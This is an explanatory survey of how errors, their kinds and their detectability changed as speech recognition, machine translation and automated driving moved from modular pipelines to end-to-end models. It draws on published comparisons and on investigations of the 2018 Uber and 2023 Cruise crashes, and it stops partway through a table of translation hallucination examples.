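# How Failures Changed When Engineered Pipelines Gave Way to End-to-End Learning

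## Engineered pipelines and end-to-end models

Systems for speech recognition, machine translation and automated driving turn raw input (sound, text or camera images) into a final output (a transcript, a translation or a steering command). For decades, engineers built these systems as chains of modules, called engineered pipelines. Each module did one job that its designers could state in advance, then passed its result, called an intermediate output, to the next module in a fixed format. The point where one module hands its result to the next is called an interface. An end-to-end model replaces the chain. Developers train it as a whole to go from raw input to final output, and nothing in between has to make sense to a human reader. All three fields have moved toward end-to-end models, to different degrees. This has changed how many errors occur, which kinds occur, and how easily people notice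 them. Developers of AI agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps, are now making a similar move.

The classical speech recogniser is an example of an engineered pipeline. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) divides it into four components: a stage that extracts acoustic features from the signal, an acoustic model that relates those features to speech sounds, a language model that scores how likely a sequence of words is, and a search that combines the scores and picks a sentence. A pronunciation lexicon, which listed how each word sounds, linked the sounds to the words. Developers trained the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately and curated the lexicon by hand, according to *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017).

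A driving pipeline had more stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes sensing, localisation on a map, perception (which objects are where, and how fast they are moving), prediction of where they will go over the next several seconds, path planning, and control of steering, throttle and brakes. An engineer could stop the pipeline at perception and compare its list of objects with the video.

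### Three changes under one name

The term "end-to-end" has more meanings than the definition above suggests. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it "increasingly overloaded" in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues list eight senses of it for speech recognition alone. Three changes matter for the study of failures, and people often treat them as one.

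In joint training, a single error signal, measured at the final output, adjusts every part of the system. The training software compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (backpropagation), and nudges each one accordingly. Joint training is distinct from the loss of readable intermediate outputs, which a person could inspect while the system ran, and from the removal of hand-written rules, such as grammars, lexicons and "if the light is red, stop".

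NVIDIA's steering network combined all three changes. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a small network of about 250,000 parameters to map camera pixels directly to a steering command. The only training signal was the human driver's steering angle, with no labels for features such as lane markings. They intended the later layers to act as a controller, but noted that they could not say where the detection of road features ended and the steering began.

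Most systems are not like that. In translation, statistical models replaced hand-written rules long before joint training arrived. *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) contrasted commercial systems, which used vocabularies and grammars defined by linguists, with Google's research system, which learned statistically from billions of words of text. By October 2007 Google had replaced its third-party, rule-based software with its own statistical system, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). The new system was still a pipeline. It combined a model of the target language with a separately estimated table of phrase translations, and an engineer could look up entries in that table.

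Developers can also train a system's parts jointly and keep its outputs readable. UniAD, a driving system that Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, has distinct parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, and its developers trained them towards the final driving plan. As the Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." A structured learned system is one that developers train jointly but that still produces intermediate outputs people can inspect, or runs beside separate checks.

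*Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) surveys systems that turn speech in one language into text in another, including jointly trained ones that write a transcript along the way. A transcript consists of discrete words, and backpropagation cannot pass through discrete choices. Some designers therefore give the translation component the network's internal values from the transcription step instead of the words. The transcript is then a by-product, and a person who reads it sees something close to what the translation component received, but not identical to it.

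Some systems do the reverse and join separately trained parts through an interface that nobody can read. Many recent speech recognisers attach a speech encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers called vectors, to a large language model. Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026), in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, note that different developers usually design and train the two halves independently, and that in the standard recipe only a small connector between them gets any joint training. Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, reduced the connector to one linear layer and left both halves unchanged. The resulting system got about 3% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings and 7% on harder ones. They then compared the vectors crossing the interface with the language model's own vectors for words, on a scale where 1 means the same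 direction and 0 means unrelated. A typical vocabulary entry scored between 0.55 and 0.63 against its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, but the speech vectors scored between 0.11 and 0.14, so looking up the nearest word for each one would not yield a transcript.

### Why engineers merged the modules

One motive was that information gets lost at interfaces. Sperber and Paulik show where, for a speech translator built as a chain of recogniser and text translator. Write X for the speech, S for a possible transcript and T for a translation. The best translation is the T that maximises

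Σ_S P(T | S, X) · P(S | X),

a sum over every possible transcript, each weighted by its probability given the sound, with the sound still available to the translator. The simple pipeline makes two cuts. It drops X from the first factor, so the translator works from words alone. It then keeps only the single most probable S, so a wrong transcript goes forward as if it were certain.

Translating speech from a transcript can lose information even when the transcript is perfect. Sperber and Paulik give the English sentence "this is my niece, Lucy", in which the speaker may be introducing Lucy or telling Lucy who somebody else is. The two readings need quite different sentences in Japanese, and the tone of voice that distinguishes them is missing from the transcript. Modular driving systems also lose information between modules. They commonly reduce each moving object to a three-dimensional box,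 as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains, and later modules cannot recover what the box omits. A box around a pedestrian gives a position and a size, but not which way the person is looking.

Engineers also worried that each module was optimised for its own target. Guan and colleagues write that perception modules may be optimised for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. For instance, a score that counts missed objects penalises missing a parked car across the street as much as missing a cyclist directly ahead. Bojarski and colleagues' central argument was that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because they are easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving. Writing rules by hand was also laborious, and Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that nobody can write a rule for every traffic situation because the range is effectively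 unbounded.

These arguments are good but not decisive. Prabhavalkar and colleagues think it is unclear whether separating the acoustic and language models harms accuracy, because a separate language model can learn from plain text, which is far more plentiful than transcribed speech. Sperber and Paulik found a similar shortage in speech translation, where few recordings were paired with translations. Developers made up for the shortage with data and methods from the older pipelines, which risked bringing back some of the problems they had hoped to escape. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* also credits pipelines with predictable behaviour within their established capabilities. The case for merging therefore depended on having enough examples of the whole task, from input to final output, and the three fields acquired enough at different times.

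### When the change came

Of the fields covered here, driving was the first to try end-to-end learning and took the longest to adopt it. Bojarski and colleagues date ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle on public roads, to 1989. A successor project ended in 2004 with a small radio-controlled car that crashed about every 20 metres on average in complex surroundings. NVIDIA's network followed in 2016, and Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network in 2024.

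Machine translation changed faster. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) reported that their end-to-end model made 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based production system when people compared the two systems' translations of isolated simple sentences. They also warned that neural translators sometimes leave part of the input untranslated.

Speech recognition moved to end-to-end learning in stages, with neural networks first replacing single modules in the existing pipeline. Google first used a streaming end-to-end recogniser in a product in 2019, on the Pixel 4 phone. It still relied on an added component that steered it towards expected phrases. Prabhavalkar and colleagues observed in 2023 that end-to-end models dominated academic debate while commercial use lagged behind.

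### Describing a failure

A system's failure profile is the mix of errors it makes. Each error has a kind, a detectability and a severity. Kind is what went wrong, such as a misheard word, a skipped sentence or an invented one. Detectability is how likely a user, reviewer or monitoring program is to notice the error before it does harm. Severity is how much harm the error does if nobody corrects it.

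Standard measures capture little of this. The usual one for speech recognition is the word error rate,

(substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken.

Two transcripts of the same 1,000-word recording can both have a word error rate of 5% but contain different kinds of errors. One might have 50 wrong words scattered through it, while the other has 10 wrong words and a fluent 40-word passage that nobody said.

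Suppose an editor checks one randomly chosen stretch of 100 words from each transcript against the recording. The editor will find about five slips in the first transcript and about one in the second, and has roughly an 85% chance of missing the second transcript's invented passage altogether. The editor will probably judge the second transcript better. A reader without the recording is even worse off, because many scattered slips produce noticeably odd sentences, while the invented passage reads naturally. Severity also depends on which words are wrong. One slip that changes "fifteen" to "fifty" in a prescription can matter more than all the other errors in either transcript.

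Invented text of this sort is called a hallucination, meaning fluent output with no basis in the input. In an extreme case, a failed experiment in *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) fed short frames of raw audio into a language model that had never learned from sound. The model produced fluent text unrelated to the recording, with a word error rate of about 94%. A recogniser that printed nothing would have a similar error rate, 100%, although users would notice a blank transcript more easily than an invented one.

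Error rates also depend on the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Moumen and colleagues trained several speech recognisers on audiobook readings. Two of the smaller ones had nearly equal error rates on clean audiobook speech, 2.59% and 2.61%, but on a more varied collection of English speech their error rates were 16.9% and 28.1%. The varied recordings may simply be harder, but both models were tested on the same ones, and the gap between them could not have been predicted from their audiobook scores.

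### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A comparison of an old pipeline with a new end-to-end model usually can't isolate the effect of architecture, because too much else changed at the same time.

Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, ran one of the more careful comparisons. They trained a hybrid system (a classical pipeline with a neural acoustic model) and an end-to-end model on the same audiobook corpus. These are the word error rates of their baseline versions:

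| Training speech | Test recordings | Hybrid pipeline | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | clean | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| 100 hours | harder | 18.6% | 40.8% |
| 960 hours | clean | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 960 hours | harder | 10.0% | 15.4% |

The end-to-end model performs far worse than the hybrid when trained on 100 hours of speech, but nearly matches it on clean recordings when trained on 960. Neither design changed, so the additional data explains the smaller gap. The comparison was not entirely equal, because the hybrid used a separate language model and the end-to-end baseline did not.

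The best hybrid in that study still beat the best end-to-end model, by more than 40% on the harder recordings. Within a few years the order had reversed. Prabhavalkar and colleagues put the error rates of the best published hybrids at around 2.3% and 4.9% on the two test sets, and those of the best end-to-end systems at 1.8% and 3.7%. The improvement came partly from new network designs, from tens of thousands of hours of untranscribed speech, and from distorting the training recordings to add variety, which also improved hybrid systems.

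The effect of end-to-end learning is harder to isolate in driving. NVIDIA's network learned from about 72 hours of driving and steered using a single camera. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the later success of end-to-end driving to training on millions of hours from large fleets, so two systems called end-to-end can differ enormously in data and size. They can also differ in sensors. Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 ran an engineered pipeline, but a 2026 robotaxi differs from it in nearly every other respect too. People also tend to give a better system harder work and watch it less closely, so the harm per error can rise while the error rate falls.

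Experiments that give both designs the same data and the same test provide stronger evidence, but there are too few of them. Sperber and Paulik complained in 2020 that researchers trying to make speech translation models learn from less data often tested only one amount. The audiobook results show that a different amount can change the outcome.

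## How errors arose and spread in engineered pipelines

### Speech recognition with a fixed vocabulary

Classical speech recognisers used a formula that Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM adopted in the 1970s. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that he and a colleague had both written theses in information theory, so they quickly began to treat speech as a message passing through a noisy channel. The speaker starts with a sentence, the voice and the microphone turn it into sound, and the recogniser has to infer the sentence from the sound.

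Write X for the audio and W for a possible sequence of words. The recogniser needs the W that is most probable given X, and Bayes' theorem gives that probability as

P(W | X) = P(X | W) · P(W) / P(X).

P(X) is the same for every candidate sentence, so it can't affect the ranking. The recogniser therefore picks the W that maximises

P(X | W) · P(W).

The acoustic model estimates P(X | W), using the pronunciation dictionary to break each word into a sequence of speech sounds, and the language model estimates P(W).

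This split allows one module to correct another. Renals and Hain (2013), in *Speech Recognition*, use the old example of "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", which sound nearly the same. Suppose the acoustic model makes the sound twice as likely under "wreck a nice beach", while the language model makes "recognize speech" a hundred times more likely. Multiplying the two favours "recognize speech" by fifty to one. The same arithmetic works against anyone who says something unusual, so a speaker who really did say "wreck a nice beach" would probably be misrecognised. Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2009), in *Which words are hard to recognize?*, cite earlier findings that recognisers make more errors on infrequent words, on short words and on very loud or fast speech.

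Because the formula is a product, an error in one factor can also ruin the result. IBM's language model estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences in a body of text. A sequence that never occurred in the text would have a probability of zero, and the recogniser would get it wrong however clearly the speaker pronounced it. Jelinek's group fixed this by blending in the counts for word pairs and single words. The two factors were also badly matched in scale. The acoustic model treated successive slices of sound, about a hundredth of a second apart, as more independent than they are, which made its probabilities too low. Renals and Hain explain that engineers compensated by multiplying the logarithm of the language model's probability by a correction factor.

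Blending could not help with a word missing from the dictionary, because the recogniser could not write that word and wrote similar-sounding ones instead. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Modelling New Words* (2003), a news sentence begins "Members of Charleston Symphony Orchestra". The recogniser did not have "Symphony" in its vocabulary and produced "Members of Charleston simple your stroke", so it got "Orchestra" wrong too. On average the spread was smaller. *New words* (Hetherington, 1995) found about 1.5 word errors for each unknown word, some of them in neighbouring words that the dictionary did contain.

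Bazzi (2002), in *Modelling Out-of-Vocabulary Words for Robust Speech Recognition*, measured the effect of words missing from the dictionary on a telephone service that answered questions about the weather. The word error rate was 14% for utterances with only known words and 51% for utterances with at least one unknown word. The missing words caused only part of the difference. Callers who used unknown words were often asking about something other than the weather, and Bazzi notes that such questions were harder to recognise anyway.

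Unknown words were often names, so the errors tended to affect important words. But the errors were fairly easy to spot, since output like "simple your stroke" makes no sense in a sentence about an orchestra. Engineers could also predict this kind of error, because any word missing from the vocabulary list would fail. Bazzi added a catch-all entry for unknown words, built from word fragments, which detected 70% of the unknown words with a false alarm rate below 3%.

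### Phrase-based translation

IBM's researchers applied the same formula to translation. Given a foreign sentence F, the system looked for the English sentence E that maximised P(F | E) · P(E). In phrase-based systems, the main kind before neural translation, the first factor came largely from a phrase table. To build one, software matched words across a large collection of sentences and their translations, then recorded which short runs of words, not necessarily grammatical phrases, tended to correspond. To translate a new sentence, the system cut it into runs, replaced each with a translation from the table, tried different orders, and used a language model to favour results that looked like English.

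Each of these parts had a typical fault. The phrase table had no entry for words that never occurred in the training text, and systems usually copied such words into the output unchanged. German was especially difficult because it forms long compounds freely. A table might contain the German words for "hospital" and "administration" but not *Krankenhausverwaltung*, which would then appear untranslated in the English sentence.

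Word order was harder because ten phrases can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, so systems limited how far a phrase could move. German often puts a verb at the end of a clause, which may be far from its place in English. *Ich habe das Buch, das du mir geschenkt hast, gestern gelesen* means "Yesterday I read the book that you gave me", but a phrase-based system might produce "I have the book that you gave me yesterday read". The language model only partly prevented such errors because it scored just a few words at a time, and most short stretches of that sentence are acceptable English.

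Even a reader who knows no German can see that something is wrong there. It is less obvious that the meaning has changed too, because "yesterday" now seems to refer to when the speaker received the book. Phrase-based systems could also produce grammatical sentences with the wrong meaning. The German *Bank* can mean a bench or a bank, so a system could write "the money is on the bench" when the money was in the bank. Broken grammar was therefore a useful but unreliable warning sign.

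Some developers added a module that analysed the grammar of the German sentence and moved its words into English order before translation began. This improved the translations on average but added a new source of errors. If the module analysed the grammar incorrectly, the translation system could receive words in an order that neither language uses.

### Why errors do not simply multiply

A short calculation shows why long chains of modules worry engineers. Suppose a pipeline has four stages and each one is right 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, and any single failure spoils the result, then the whole pipeline is right with probability

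0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

If a pipeline has four stages and each is independently right 95% of the time, almost one result in five is wrong. With ten such stages, the pipeline would be right only 60% of the time. For a four-stage pipeline to be right 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

Real stages do not fail independently, however, because failures tend to cluster on difficult inputs, such as a recording from a noisy street or a road at night. The pipeline would be right 95% of the time if all four stages failed on the same 5% of inputs, and 80% of the time if no two stages ever failed on the same input. The true figure lies between these, and assuming independence gives an estimate close to the bottom of the range.

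A later stage can also repair an earlier one's mistake, which the multiplication leaves out. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2018) gives the hypothetical example of a recogniser that lacks the name "Prashanth" and always writes "Pression" instead. Because the error is consistent, a correction module can learn to reverse it from enough examples. The paper also gives the example of a recogniser that writes "eye rack" for "Iraq", which a later module could correct using the rest of the sentence.

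Without such a module, the next stage may make the error worse. An English reader can say "eye rack" aloud and work out that the speaker meant "Iraq". But if a translation program correctly translates the transcript, the output will contain the other language's words for an eye and a rack, which no longer sound like "Iraq", so its reader can't recover the meaning the same way.

Designers knew about this danger and delayed firm decisions where they could. Bazzi points out that most recognisers combined the scores from all their modules in a single search instead of settling one stage before starting the next. The classical recogniser was therefore less sequential than diagrams usually show. An automated car is less able to delay decisions, because it must keep acting on its current estimate of what is in the road.

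### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV using Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the system's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash.

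Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip. The problems began in classification. The software sorted each object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and used the class to predict its path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could project a path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

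It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The logs show the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
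| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

A wrong label need not have been fatal, because anything moving sideways into the car's path is a hazard. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, the record of her earlier positions. It could not calculate her speed or direction from a single position, so it treated her as stationary by default. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic, although she was walking across it.

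The planning module used these predictions. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer to the right of what the system had classified as a stationary object. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

The system now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers expected false alarms and added the delay so that the car would not brake violently for nothing. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. The car travelled almost 19 metres during that second. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether.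 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown because hard braking would not have prevented the collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The braking delay is a clear case of one stage amplifying another's faults. Uber's engineers knew that perception was unreliable and delayed braking to allow for it. The delay protected against false detections but also slowed the response to real objects.

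Uber relied on the operator to intervene when the automated system did not. She was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian once the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before the impact, and could have stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

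The operator's attention depended on how the software usually behaved, so she was not the independent safeguard she was meant to be. People who supervise a system that rarely needs intervention tend to stop watching, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

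Uber had also switched off another safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

### San Francisco, 2023

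On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise's system was also modular, although at least its prediction module used machine learning. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two partly redacted reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The woman crossed against the signal, passed in front of the Cruise car, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. No later stage used this prediction, because the software did not consider collisions between other road users.

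The software then lost track of her, detecting her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, according to the technical report, but the car did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before contact, in response to an unidentified obstacle in its lane. It hit her at 18.6 mph.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a separate collision detection subsystem that determined whether the car stayed put or pulled out of traffic after a crash, depending on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. This subsystem misclassified the run-over as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. Koopman attributes the error partly to the lost tracking and partly to the car's body, which blocked the roof sensors' view of the area where she was. The car set off again about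 a twentieth of a second after stopping, dragging her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car stopped early only because a module unrelated to pedestrians detected a wheel fault. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin. The module registered this as a fault and brought the car gradually to a halt, which may have spared her up to 80 more feet of dragging. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the perception software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

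The technical investigators found that no hardware or software component had broken down. Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible, since a stopped car can cause further crashes. The pullover caused harm because the module that selected it had the wrong description of the collision, and no step required anyone to check that description before the car moved. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

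Pipelines could therefore fail as severely as any system that replaced them, but in both crashes investigators could identify the faulty step from recorded data. In Tempe, they could trace the software's changing labels for the woman and see where it lost her tracking history. Uber changed its software to keep that history, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. When Uber replayed the crash data through a later version, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Cruise found that its software had misidentified the type of collision and wrote an update that would have kept the car still.

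Neither company had found its fault beforehand, although both could inspect their systems' intermediate outputs. Uber's operators had reported pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained its operators for such encounters, but its software had no provision for them. Cruise's fault was much harder to find by watching the cars drive. The recalled software dated back to October 2021, and Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's closing summary, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, including five collisions.

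Even on the night of the crash, human-readable information did not reach the people who needed it. Koopman reports that Cruise's remote contractors could see and hear the woman being run over, yet the company first logged the crash as a minor collision. Its crisis team did not establish until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, that the car had moved with her underneath.

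## Translation: fewer errors, and some that are harder to notice

A phrase-based translator had to account for every word of the source sentence, even if it just copied the word into the output unchanged. The neural translators that replaced it from 2016 did not have to do this. They made far fewer errors, and their sentences read much better, but they also dropped phrases without leaving a visible gap and occasionally produced a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

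### One token at a time

A neural translator is a single network with two halves, trained jointly on sentences paired with human translations. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and the decoder uses them to write the translation from left to right, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Fragments let the system handle words missing from its training text. In an example from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017), the German word *choreographiertes* did not occur in the training text. The neural system received it as "chore", "ograph" and "iertes" and correctly wrote "choreographed", while a phrase-based system copied the German word.

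At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and on the tokens it has already written. Write x for the source and y_1, y_2 and so on for the tokens of the translation, the last of which is a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of the whole translation is

P(y | x) = ∏_t P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x),

the product of the probabilities at every position t.

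IBM's older formula, P(F | E) · P(E), had one factor for matching the source and another for good English. The neural formula does not separate the two. If a decoder has just written "once upon a", the next token will almost certainly be "time", whatever the source contains. A token can get a high probability because it fits the source or because it fits the earlier words, and an engineer cannot tell which from the probability alone.

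*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) describes a neural translator as a language model of the target language that also receives a representation of the source sentence. No explicit mechanism makes it translate the whole sentence. If the sentence is unlike anything in the training data, its representation may have little influence on the output, and the decoder can keep generating well-formed text from its own previous words.

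### Which errors became rarer

The first detailed comparison, *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016), analysed 600 sentences from 12 TED talks translated from English into German. Professional translators had corrected the output of one neural and three phrase-based systems, changing as little as possible. The neural output needed about 16 edits per 100 words and the best phrase-based output about 22, a reduction of 26%.

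Word order improved most. The translators had to move words or groups of words 173 times in the neural output, compared with 354 times in the output of the best phrase-based system. Misplaced verbs, the classic fault of phrase-based translation into German, fell by 70%. Wrong word endings fell by 19%, and wrong, missing or extra words fell by 17%. The placement of *nicht* ("not") hardly improved, with 10 errors in the neural output and 12 in the phrase-based output, because it often depends on what the speaker meant to deny.

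More training data can't explain this result. The neural system learned from about 120 million words of translated text, while the best phrase-based system had 175 million, plus 3.1 billion words of text in the target language alone. Combining eight networks gave the neural system an advantage, but the comparison is still good evidence that the design itself improved word order. A follow-up, *Neural versus phrase-based MT quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2018), added translation from English into French and found that proper nouns remained a weakness of neural systems.

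The pattern was similar in other languages, though the gains were smaller. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017), in *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation*, compared the best systems of each type from a 2016 competition on news text. They covered nine directions: English to and from Czech, German, Romanian and Russian, and English to Finnish. Software classified the errors by comparing each output with one human translation. These are the average changes from phrase-based to neural:

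| Error type | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word ending | −14.6% | −7.9% |
| Wrong word order | −12.8% | −11.9% |
| Wrong, missing or extra word | −0.6% | −1.4% |

The first two types of error make a sentence ungrammatical or awkward, so a reader can often spot them without knowing the source language. The third type includes most errors that alter the meaning, and it barely changed, though it rose by 5.3% from Russian into English. The comparison may understate the effect of the new design, since many of the phrase-based systems already contained neural language models. It also leaves open whether omissions rose while other wrong words fell, because the software did not reliably separate the two.

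In *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017) trained three systems on the same 4.8 million English-Croatian sentence pairs, and two annotators marked every error in 100 translated news sentences. The neural system made 54% fewer errors than the basic phrase-based one. Counting both annotators' marks, words with a fluency error fell from 641 to 188, while words with an accuracy error fell only from 369 to 266. Omissions rose from 35 marked words to 49. These numbers are small, and the annotators agreed only modestly on what counted as an omission, but the increase is consistent with the neural system's lack of any mechanism to ensure that it translates the whole source sentence.

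### Errors that leave no trace

Van Brussel, Tezcan and Macken's *A Fine-grained Error Analysis* went further by examining whether someone reading only the Dutch side of an English-to-Dutch translation could tell that something was missing. It used 665 sentences from non-fiction, journalism and companies' external communication to compare three commercial systems: Systran's rule-based translator, Google's phrase-based translator and its neural successor.

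| | Rule-based | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with no error | 12% | 20% | 33% |
| All errors | 3,140 | 2,272 | 1,191 |
| Word-order errors | 372 | 311 | 42 |
| Words translated by something unrelated | 0 | 9 | 44 |
| Omissions | 43 | 115 | 62 |
| Omissions a Dutch reader would not suspect | 3 | 26 | 43 |

The neural system made about half as many errors as the phrase-based one, and about half as many omissions. But 69% of its omissions left no sign in the Dutch, compared with 23% of the phrase-based system's, so the number of invisible omissions rose from 26 to 43. In one example the English ends with "Grossman told me", and the Dutch ends with the equivalent of "Grossman told", which doesn't sound wrong in Dutch. The neural system also dropped more words at a time, including at least one run of four.

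Some of the neural system's mistranslations had no plausible connection to the source word. For example, it translated "grace" in "to grace the streets of Glasgow" as *grazen*, Dutch for "to graze". This error and many others were easy to notice. The annotators marked 226 of the neural system's content words as odd choices in Dutch, up from 91 for the phrase-based system.

This comparison is weaker evidence about architecture than the Croatian one. Google's phrase-based output dated from 2014 and its neural output from 2017, so the training data probably changed too, and different people annotated the two outputs. The Google comparison is better evidence about what users experienced, because people used these products.

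A translation is fluent but inadequate when it reads well but gives the wrong meaning. In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) estimated how often 36 systems produced such translations. The systems, half neural and half phrase-based, translated TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. The researchers scored fluency by how predictable the words were to a language model, and adequacy by how closely the output matched a human translation in wording and meaning.

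In every system, fewer than 2% of sentences were classed as fluent but inadequate, and the true figure may be lower because the method tended to overrate fluency. Neural systems consistently produced more such sentences than phrase-based ones. The rate was highest when a neural system trained on general text translated talks from Chinese, and extra training on talks reduced it. A Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young was translated as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed".

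The 2% figure covers only drastic failures. Martindale and colleagues used randomly paired sentences to set the threshold for inadequacy, so a translation counted as inadequate only if it was about as far from the right meaning as an unrelated sentence. A translation that lost only the word "not" would probably have passed. The figure therefore doesn't conflict with the Dutch results, where most invisible errors were one or two missing words.

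### Long sentences

Early neural systems did worse on long sentences. In the TED talks, neural quality fell about twice as fast as phrase-based quality once sentences exceeded 35 words, although the neural system was still better. In the news text, where sentences are longer, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena found that phrase-based systems overtook neural ones at roughly 40 words.

Koehn and Knowles found the crossover at about 60 tokens in translation from English into Spanish. They attributed the neural system's worst results, on sentences of 80 tokens or more, to output that was too short, at about 86% of the expected length. In a separate German-to-English test, they counted dropped words directly for two systems with the same overall score. The neural system dropped an estimated 5.9% of about 64,000 source words, and the phrase-based system dropped 3.5%.

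The weakness on long sentences did not last. Van Brussel and colleagues found that Google's 2017 system made errors in 12% of the words, both in sentences of at least 40 words and in sentences of at most 10. The phrase-based system made errors in 39% of the words in the long sentences and 24% in the short ones. The study had only 38 long sentences, but the gap between the systems is large. The weakness seems to have been specific to particular early networks, and better designs removed it within about two years.

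### Hallucination on unfamiliar text

The most serious new failure was hallucination, and it depended heavily on the kind of text. Koehn and Knowles trained separate German-to-English systems on five kinds of text (law, medicine, software, the Koran and film subtitles) and then tested each system on all five. The subtitle *Schaue um dich herum* means "Look around you". Systems trained on other material translated it as follows:

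| Training text | Neural output | Phrase-based output |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
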